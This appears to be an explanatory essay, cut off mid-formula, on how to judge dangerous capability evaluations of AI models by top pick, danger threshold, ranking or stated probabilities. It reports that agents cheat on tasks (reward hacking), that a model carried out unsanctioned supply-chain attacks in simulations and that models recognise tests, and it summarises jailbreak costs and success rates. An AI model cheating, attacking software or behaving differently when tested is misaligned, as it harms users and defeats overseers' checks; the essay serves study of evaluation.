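# Judging dangerous capability evaluations: the riskiest model, a danger threshold, the full ranking or stated probabilities

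## What these evaluations predict, and four ways to mark the prediction

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, as do government institutes and private testing firms. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. During 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe those releases in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence.

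A company that adds safeguards because of a test result is predicting what people would do with the model, or what the model would do, outside the laboratory. Once the outcome is known, there is more than one way to mark that prediction. One evaluator might identify the most dangerous model but rank the rest in reverse order, while another might rank every model correctly but give probabilities that are far too high. It isn't obvious which evaluator did better, and the answer matters to anyone deciding whose warnings to heed.

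### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a current example of a dangerous capability evaluation on 1 December 2026. Its test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into from start to finish without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The builders had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models found their own attack paths.

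AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which is normal for an evaluation meant to find out what a model can do without restrictions. AISI warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as in public use. The Zero Energy range is also a simulation, though it has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges. AISI noted that those ranges lacked the active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts that an attacker would meet on a well-defended real network.

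To test safeguards, the tester instead leaves the protections on and tries to get past them, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking AI models, keeps a public record of such results called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 54 models, it gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The November 2026 figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, they are 5.7% and 6.2%.

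Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a second set of scores of this kind, the Safety Index, which covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Gray Swan is one of the supporters of a risk taxonomy released alongside it, so the two efforts are not wholly separate. A model that refused everything would top a test that measured only refusals, so Artificial Analysis also measures how often each model answers harmless requests on the same subjects. It averages the two rates, giving more weight to refusals. A high score means that a model refuses harmful requests and few harmless ones. Capability tests are the main way to measure how much a bomb-maker would gain from the answers that slip through.

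Other evaluations test a model's tendencies, meaning what it does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats to complete them, which researchers call reward hacking. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

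Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that the field lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring them, because a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. The Gray Swan percentages measure behaviour in 25 scenarios, and applying them to other scenarios requires a further assumption.

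The same model can rank high on one kind of test and low on another. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest network AISI has built on every attempt, but it also has the lowest chemical, biological and cheating figures among the newest models on Gray Swan's front page. Someone asked to name the riskiest current model could defend putting it first or near last, depending on which kind of test they trusted and which harm they had in mind. A person can misuse a model only if the model is able to help and its safeguards fail. For a model to do damage on its own, it needs a harmful tendency as well as the ability. A capability evaluation measures only the ability, so scoring it as a predictor of incidents partly means scoring a guess that the other conditions will be present.

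### From a score to a prediction

A model's score on an evaluation is easy to confuse with a measure of how well the evaluation predicts harm. Irregular, a security testing firm, worked with OpenAI on a set of 226 hacking challenges built around real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. To score the evaluation itself, one would take what those results implied about future harm and later compare it with any harm the two models turned out to be involved in. Similarly, a carefully set school exam can be poor at predicting how pupils do later.

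The score also depends on how much effort the testers put in, which complicates the comparison. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain class in a standard test. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so failure proves rather little. An evaluation can therefore make a bad prediction about a model because its testers gave up too early.

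Even a precise score is not enough to forecast how many break-ins will occur. On chemical weapons, Gray Swan's score was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold gap. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once and about a 95% chance with Neon, which is less than a twofold gap. Attempts are not quite independent, because attackers learn. The number of break-ins also depends on how many people try and how persistent they are, which laboratory testing cannot measure.

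An incident here is a documented event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. How severe an event must be to count makes a large difference. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports of AI agents misbehaving, drawn from public posts. It rates 1,468 as negligible, meaning no real damage, and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A test that predicts negligible events well might be useless for predicting severe ones.

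Incident counts also need to be adjusted for exposure, meaning how much a model is used and by whom. In an invented example, a popular model has 50 incidents in 10 million sessions and an obscure one has 5 in 100,000. The popular model has ten times as many incidents, but its rate is 5 per million sessions, compared with 50 for the obscure model. An evaluator who had called the obscure model more dangerous would be wrong if judged by the count but right if judged by the rate. The 3,607 reports come without usage figures, so they can't be converted into rates.

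The base rate is the share of models, or of sessions, in which the harmful event occurs. An evaluation has to be more accurate than a guess based on the base rate alone. If one model in fifty has a serious incident, a tester who clears every model without examining any will be right 98% of the time. The base rate per session is far lower, since even a model that has had a serious incident does no harm in the great majority of sessions. An accuracy figure therefore can't be judged without knowing the base rate and whether it counts models or sessions.

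### Six invented models

In an invented example of this disagreement, four evaluators each test the same six models, A to F, before they go on sale. Evaluations P and Q only rank the models from most to least risky. Evaluations R and S also state the probability that each model will have a serious incident in the year after the sale. Over that year, the models cause harm at the rates in the table, and only A has a serious incident.

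| Model | Harms per million sessions | Serious incident | Place in P | Place in Q | Probability in R | Probability in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | yes | 1 | 3 | .95 | .60 |
| B | 12 | no | 6 | 1 | .90 | .20 |
| C | 8 | no | 5 | 2 | .85 | .10 |
| D | 3 | no | 4 | 4 | .80 | .05 |
| E | 2 | no | 3 | 5 | .75 | .03 |
| F | 1 | no | 2 | 6 | .70 | .02 |

Which evaluation is best? P put A first, and A was the model that had the serious incident, but P ranked the other five in the reverse of their true order. Q did not put A first, but it put the three most harmful models in the first three places and the three least harmful after them in the right order. R ranked all six correctly, but its probabilities implied that nearly all of them would have a serious incident. S gave the same ranking as R with much lower probabilities.

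S looks best, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which it would be the worst choice. P, Q and R are harder to compare. An inspector with time to examine only one model would be better off with P than Q. A hospital choosing the safest model to buy would do badly with P, which ranks F, the least harmful of the six, as the second most dangerous. An insurer could rely on R to decide which model should carry the highest premium, but would overcharge for nearly all of them.

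These reactions reflect four ways to judge an evaluation. The first checks whether the model it rated riskiest turned out to be the worst. The second uses a danger threshold, a fixed line on the evaluation's score, and checks whether the models past the line are the ones that go on to cause harm, with few misses (harmful models left unflagged) and few false alarms (harmless models flagged). The third compares the full ranking, from most to least risky, with the order of later harm. The fourth applies to evaluations that state probabilities and marks them by how close those probabilities come to what happened, so R loses marks for its .70 on a model that had no serious incident.

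Few authors argue the question in exactly these terms, so the positions here come partly from the kinds of results evaluators choose to publish. Those choices are a fair guide to what evaluators think a result is for, though most publish more than one kind.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* focuses on the extreme case. According to its subtitle, frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. The reasoning is that an attacker can choose which model to attack. FAR.AI's researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against a set of models to look for universal jailbreaks, and worked out attackers' costs for each model. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. This tests safeguards, not capabilities, but the same reasoning would apply to capability tests. Gray Swan also reports the extremes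 when it summarizes its public attack contests. For the November 2026 contest, which had 24 models, it names the hardest to break (GPT-6.1 Terra, broken in 0.3% of attempts) and the easiest (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%).

Developers judge models against thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers revisions to two of the company's capability thresholds, one for models that can automate AI research and one for models that can help develop novel chemical and biological weapons. Such a policy depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, not on how it ranks against its competitors.

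Any leaderboard, including the Safety Index, gives the full ranking. Scores often also show how far apart the models are. In Irregular's result, GPT-6 Astra is well above GPT-5.6 Sol, having solved 38% of the challenges compared with 15%.

Stated probabilities are the rarest of the four, at least for single models. Each week, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* publishes probabilities that a group of leading AI models produces for AI-related and other catastrophes, but these apply to the world as a whole rather than to any single model. Anthropic's report comes closer by giving many of its conclusions as likelihoods, but it uses words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which nobody can score without agreeing on the numbers they stand for. Researchers also have not settled how to put such numbers on the risks of advanced AI. *Open Problems in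 AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to produce a research agenda.

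## The case for judging an evaluation by the riskiest model it names

If we judge an evaluation only by the model it ranks as riskiest, P succeeds on the six invented models because it ranks A first, and Q fails because it ranks B first. The rest of P's list does not count against it.

That judgment seems harsh on Q, but it makes sense if a regulator can take only one model off the market. If people used all six models equally, A would cause 40 of every 66 harms, so the evaluation's main task would be to identify A. Removing the model P names would prevent 61% of the harm, compared with 18% for the model Q names.

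### Attackers can shop around

An attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, which is another reason to focus on the riskiest model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, made this weakest-model argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026.

FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its researchers collected public jailbreaks, added a few of their own and combined them into roughly 1,500 attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. The estimates assume that the attacker has the same tools. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every subject area cost $58, and one for hacking alone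 cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

The average of those four costs is over $7,000, but an attacker who can choose among them pays at most $58. FAR.AI also considers its figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. The test did not include attacks that adapt after each refusal.

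FAR.AI publishes a ranking from least to most secure, but it is complete only for the weaker models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood the attacks, so the test doesn't show which is more secure. Finding out would cost a lot more money, and the answer would make no difference to an attacker who can use Grok. A tester who needs to identify only the weakest model can stop testing early.

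The leaderboard covers only safeguards, but misuse also takes a capable model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that models' scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. The most capable model may therefore not be the easiest to break, and an attacker wants the best combination of the two. The risk also depends on how much ability a model keeps after it is jailbroken. Gleave cites one experiment in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and more recent work by Anthropic in which the loss nearly disappeared in newer models. If the newer result holds, safeguards are a fair guide to the riskiest model among models of similar ability, but a capability test alone is not.

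### How much testing it takes to find the maximum

The statistical theory of picking a winner goes back to Robert Bechhofer, who worked out in 1954 how many measurements an experimenter needs to rank several populations correctly. In the simplest version, the experimenter takes the same number of measurements from each population and picks the one with the highest average. The probability of correct selection is the chance that the chosen population has the highest true average.

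No amount of measurement can guarantee a correct selection if the top two might be exactly equal. Bechhofer therefore had the experimenter name a gap, δ, below which the choice doesn't matter. Cases where the leader is ahead by less than δ make up the indifference zone, and the guarantee covers only the cases outside it. The hardest of those, as *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) explains, is the one in which all the other candidates tie at exactly δ behind the best. With k candidates, n measurements of each and normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the probability of correct selection in that case is

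∫ Φ(z + δ√n/σ)^(k−1) φ(z) dz

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it lying below x. For six models and a 95% guarantee, δ√n/σ has to be about 3.16. On a test of pass-or-fail tasks, σ is at most 0.5. An evaluator who wants to detect a lead of ten percentage points therefore needs about 250 tasks per model, and a lead of five points takes about 1,000.

Identifying the riskiest model is easier than ranking all the models, because only the gap between first and second place has to be large. In the six-model example, A causes 28 more harms per million sessions than B, while D, E and F are spaced only one apart. The number of measurements needed to tell two models apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. If the measurements were equally noisy for every model, putting D, E and F in order would take roughly 800 times as many as telling A from B.

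In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied machine learning contests like those Kaggle hosts, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. An entrant can exploit those scores without learning anything about the subject by submitting sets of random answers, keeping the sets that get more than half the answers right, and combining them by majority vote. The combined entry ranks well on the leaderboard but does no better than a coin toss on new questions.

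Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old best. With k submissions and n test questions, the error in the best score is then at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error of the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's figure by ten, but the bound under Blum and Hardt's method by only about 1.26. Keeping every entry's score accurate is much harder. Under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can guarantee it once k passes roughly n².

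The Ladder's advantage comes from how it handles resubmissions, so it does less for the top pick than it might appear to. Blum and Hardt also prove that when the entries are fixed in advance, even the best score has an error of order √(log k / n), and plain testing achieves that for every entry at once. Six finished models that an evaluator tests once are fixed entries. The closer parallel in safety testing is a team that keeps refining its attacks against one set of questions and wants an accurate score for the strongest attack so far.

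Bechhofer's guarantee applies only to the test score. If the test measures the wrong thing, adding tasks only makes the evaluator more confident in naming the wrong model as riskiest.

### What a correct pick is worth

Correctly naming the riskiest of six models once is weak evidence that an evaluation works, since a random guess would be right one time in six. Suppose a good evaluation names the riskiest model in half of all panels, where a panel is a fresh set of six models with known outcomes. Over 12 independent panels, it would get at least five right 81% of the time, while random guessing would do so less than 4% of the time. Twelve is the smallest number of panels that gives an 80% chance of recognising the good evaluation while keeping a guesser's chance of passing below 5%. Recognising an evaluation that is right one time in three, twice as often as guessing, would take about 40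 panels.

Even 12 independent panels would be hard to find. Successive panels contain successive models from the same few developers, so an evaluator could keep being right by naming the same company every time. Larger panels help by making a lucky guess less likely. Gray Swan's safeguard tests included 54 models, and a random guess would pick the worst of them less than 2% of the time.

A correct top pick also doesn't show how dangerous that model is. If every harm rate in the example were a thousand times lower, P would still succeed, though perhaps none of the six models would be worth worrying about. P would also succeed if B's rate were 39 instead of 12, even though it ranked B last and B would be almost as bad as A. Such near-ties do happen. In a Kaggle photo contest with 8,400 questions held back for the final ranking, Blum and Hardt could statistically separate the top entry from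 only two of the next nine.

Statisticians treat selecting the best few candidates and selecting every candidate at least as good as a fixed standard as different problems, and Puri and Puri (1969) gave separate methods for them. For near-ties, an experimenter can use subset selection, which returns a shortlist that contains the best candidate with a stated probability. The shortlist gets longer when the leaders are close together. Milton and Rizvi trace subset selection to Gupta in 1956 and describe it as the main alternative to Bechhofer's approach.

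Which model an evaluation names as riskiest also depends on which models it tests. FAR.AI left open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, off the first version of its leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. A separate FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model outside the four, in 98–100% of attempts. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four models, but that doesn't make it the weakest model an attacker could use. Adding one model to a panel can make a correct top pick wrong, but it doesn't change the order of the others.

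The strongest argument for judging an evaluation by its top pick is also a reason to look further down its list. Once a developer fixes the weakest model, attackers who can choose between models will move to the next weakest. Gleave expects this to happen on a large scale, with the remaining misuse moving to open-weight models if US developers all adopted the best safeguards. A regulator who followed P's list would deal with A first and then inspect F and E, the two least harmful models. A regulator who followed Q's list would reach the three worst models in the first three inspections.

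### Counting more than first place

Someone who cares mostly about the worst model can accept these objections and still give the top of the list extra weight. The simplest way is a top-k hit rate, the share of the k worst models that appear in the evaluator's first k places. A natural choice for k is the number of models the regulator can inspect. With k = 3, Q finds all three of the worst models and P finds one. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, object that such a count gives full marks even when the first k are in reverse order. Q gets full marks despite putting A third.

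Yilmaz and her colleagues work on search engines, where the top of a list matters most. They describe a cheap method of ranking search systems that had a respectable rank correlation of 0.733 with the true order, although it put the ten best systems almost in reverse. Their alternative, average-precision correlation, starts at second place and works down the evaluator's list. At each place it takes the share of the models above that really do belong above. The average of those shares, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, is the score:

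τ_ap = [2/(N−1)] × Σ C(i)/(i−1) − 1, summing from i = 2 to N

Here N is the number of models, and C(i) is the number of models ranked above place i that belong above the model in that place. One mistake at second place lowers the share there from 1 to 0, while one mistake at sixth place lowers it only to 4/5.

P's order is A, F, E, D, C, B. At every place from the second down, A is the only model correctly ranked above the one in that place, so the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. They average 0.457, which gives a score of −0.09. Q's order is B, C, A, D, E, F, with shares of 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 0.60. Q scores much higher, even though the measure is designed to favour the top of the ranking.

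*A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced rank-biased overlap, which can give the opposite verdict. It takes the share of models that the evaluator's first d and the true first d have in common, and averages that share over every depth d with weights (1−p)p^(d−1). We can read p as the chance that a reader who has looked at one place goes on to the next. The figures below count agreement as complete from sixth place onwards.

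| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest model named | yes | no |
| Worst three found in first three places | 1 | 3 |
| Average-precision correlation | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.851 | 0.855 |

The two evaluations score the same at a p of about 0.89, where a reader is more likely than not to read all six places. For readers who tend to stop sooner, P is the better list by this measure. Choosing p therefore means deciding how many models someone will act on, and an evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

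Whether P or Q scores higher also depends on the outcome data. All these figures use the harm rates. If the only record were that A had a serious incident and the other five models did not, those five would tie. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows how to average over every order that the tied items might really have. With this averaging, P beats Q at any value of p, because Q gets no credit for placing B and C above D, E and F.

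## The case for judging it by a danger threshold

A company about to release a model needs to know whether the model is dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. Correctly identifying the riskiest model doesn't answer this, because every model on the market could be that dangerous, or none of them. An evaluation that answers it correctly is successful, regardless of how it ranks the models.

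### What happens when a model crosses the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

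OpenAI first runs automated tests on every new frontier model. For each test, it chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability in question. The company's Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, considering how sound the tests were as well as the scores. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that the question needs more expensive research, such as laboratory studies.

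On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that was enough for the company to pause any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate security incident.

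Firmer evidence came later in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, the model discovered and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra the first model over its Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

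Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. They usually respond by adding safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold instead.

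Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy included a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, but it doesn't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed one. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds. If it crosses the one for automated AI research while clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic revised that threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult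 to operationalize". Anyone judging an evaluation against a threshold that changes like this has to say which version they are using.

### Four outcomes and their costs

When an evaluation flags some models and clears the rest, each model ends up in one of four groups.

| | Serious incident | No serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | hit | false alarm |
| Not flagged | miss | correct pass |

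False alarms do harm, even though flagging everything may look like the safest policy. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. How cautious to be depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a miss.

Call the cost of a false alarm C_F, the cost of a miss C_M, and the probability of an incident p. Flagging a model is a mistake only if there would have been no incident, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. Leaving the model unflagged is a mistake only if there is an incident, so its expected cost is pC_M. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)C_F is less than pC_M, which rearranges to

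p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The line depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the line is 0.5. If a miss is 24 times as bad, the line is 1/25, or 0.04, and a company should add safeguards to a model that has a 5% chance of a serious incident.

Evaluations R and S give probabilities for the six invented models, so the rule applies directly. R's lowest probability is .70, so it flags all six. S flags A, B, C and D, and clears E and F, which it gives probabilities of .03 and .02. Only A had a serious incident. The losses below are in units of one false alarm.

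| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, line at 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| S, line at 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Flag no model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 24 |

S wins, but R's mistake is easy to fix. Someone who knew that R's probabilities were too high could move the threshold to anywhere between .90 and .95, and R would then flag only A, at no cost. A company can therefore compare its threshold with a score that isn't a probability, but it needs to know which score corresponds to a 4% chance of an incident. It can learn that only from past scores and outcomes.

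P and Q only rank the models, so someone else has to decide how many to flag. With one flag, P has no penalty, while Q has a penalty of 25 because it flags B and misses A. With three or more flags, they do equally well. Q orders the other five models better, but this doesn't reduce its penalty because none of them had a serious incident.

The rule above assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half of all incidents, flagging a dangerous model would save half as much, and the line would rise from 1/25 to 1/13, or about 0.077. S would then clear D as well. If adding safeguards is the only possible response, weak safeguards are a reason to flag fewer models. A company that could withhold the model would need to weigh that option separately.

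### Showing that a model is under the line

A single failed test proves little, so showing that a model can't do something takes many failures. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, treats this as a one-sided statistical test. The tester chooses a success rate p₀ that would be dangerous, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. The tester can conclude that the true rate is below p₀ only if a model with a rate of p₀ would rarely have so few successes (usually defined as less than 5% of the time).

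Suppose that the model never succeeds. A model with a success rate of p₀ would fail all n trials with probability (1 − p₀)^n, so the tester needs

(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05

For a dangerous rate of 1%, that takes 299 trials, and for a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299. A model that failed all 12 of its runs, the number of runs GPT-6.2 Astra made at AISI's Zero Energy network, could still have a true success rate as high as 22%. Since small chances add up over repeated attempts, the choice of p₀ depends on how many times a determined attacker would try.

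Requiring zero successes also fails some models that are well below the danger threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the dangerous rate, would succeed at least once in 299 trials 26% of the time. Allowing one success raises the number of trials required to 473, but the same model would then pass 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential procedure reduces the work by checking the results after every trial. It compares how well a dangerous rate and a safe rate fit the results so far, and stops once one fits sufficiently better than the other. With a dangerous rate of 1%, a safe rate of 0.1%, and about the same error rates as the 473-trial test, a run without any successes could stop after roughly 320 trials. A single success would add about 250 more. When the capability is absent, they report average savings of up to 40%.

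Testing for several capabilities takes more trials, because each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. One of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's corrections, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a dangerous rate of 1%, each capability would need 528 clean trials instead of 299. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them.

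For rare harms, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between a dangerous rate and one half as high. When the dangerous rate is 1%, 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. When it is 0.1%, 520 clean trials only multiply the odds of the dangerous rate by 0.77. If a tester can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the dangerous rate once that rate is below about 0.0014%.

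Better attacks help more than additional prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled campaign breaks a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. The same drop would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a dangerous rate of 0.1%. A tester learns nothing from an attack that breaks safe and dangerous models equally often, however high its success rate.

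All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers substitute tasks such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. Real attacks also combine skills. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) described months of work at Anthropic in which attempts to set joint thresholds for hacking, planning and social engineering "became really a big mess". The team instead used small experiments to simulate a year of use, with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards to a threshold, but Duvenaud said the results did not show exactly where the threshold should be.

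AISI considers tests of inability a good basis for a safety argument when a model's capabilities are low enough, but advises less confidence as the model's results approach the danger threshold. An evaluation is therefore least reliable for models near the threshold, where classification is most in doubt. A fair comparison of two evaluations should include some of these models, since almost any test can correctly place a very weak model below the threshold.

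### How late a warning can come

A model can also cross a threshold some time before anyone notices. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They put danger on a single scale, y, and take the testers' estimate to be the highest level that any test has detected. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the threshold is y\* and the AI model's true level is y_t, the chance that the testers have detected the crossing is

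1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y\* to y_t

At the moment of crossing, y_t equals y\*, so the chance of detection is zero, and it rises as the model moves further past the threshold. With a constant sensitivity of 2 per unit of danger, the testers have a 50% chance of noticing once the model is 0.35 units over the threshold and a 95% chance once it is 1.5 units over. Doubling the sensitivity halves both distances. If there are no tests for the levels just above the threshold, the testers can't detect the crossing until the model has passed that gap.

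This is a reason to set an alert below the real threshold, as Google DeepMind does. In the same example, an alert set 1.5 units below the threshold would have a 95% chance of going off by the time a model reached the threshold. The company would get fewer late warnings but more false alarms from models that never reach it.

Bova and colleagues' model allows testers to underestimate danger but not to overestimate it, because it assumes that an AI system always fails tests above its true level. The sensitivity function is also hard to measure in practice. The formula is more useful for deciding where to add tests than for calculating a company's actual delay. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

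### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the 1880s, weather forecasters argued about how to score yes-or-no warnings of rare events. Between March and May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions would favour tornadoes in each of 18 districts. Murphy (1996) sets out the results in *The Finley Affair*.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast tornado | 28 | 72 |
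| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts were still useful, as the cost rule shows. If a miss counts 24 times as much as a false alarm, his 72 false alarms and 23 misses total 624 units. Never forecasting a tornado would total 1,224, and always forecasting one would total 2,752. Finley's forecasts beat both of these strategies whenever a miss counts between about 2.6 and 117 times as much as a false alarm, but outside that range one of the two is better.

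Gilbert and others proposed scores that correct for luck. Gilbert's own measure subtracts the hits that a random forecaster would get, and gives Finley 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a mixture of infallible and random forecasts and asked what share would have to be infallible to match Finley's record. The answer is the share of tornadoes he forecast minus the share of tornado-free cases in which he gave a false alarm:

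28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523

Someone who always gives the same forecast scores zero on both measures. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from an Australian weather and climate research centre, adds the Heidke score, by which Finley's forecasts were a 36% improvement on chance. A claim that an evaluation sorts models well around a threshold therefore means little without the four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of these scores.

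Machine learning researchers often use another score, F1, which ignores correct passes. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be harmful, with recall, the share of harmful cases that the evaluation flags. OpenAI says it wants its own tests to be high in both, measured by whether a model has the capability. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This prevents an evaluator from scoring well by never raising an alarm, but it can reward one who always does. Suppose that a share π of all cases is harmful and an evaluator answers "unsafe" every time. Recall is 1, because the evaluator catches every harmful case, and precision is π. Putting these into the formula gives

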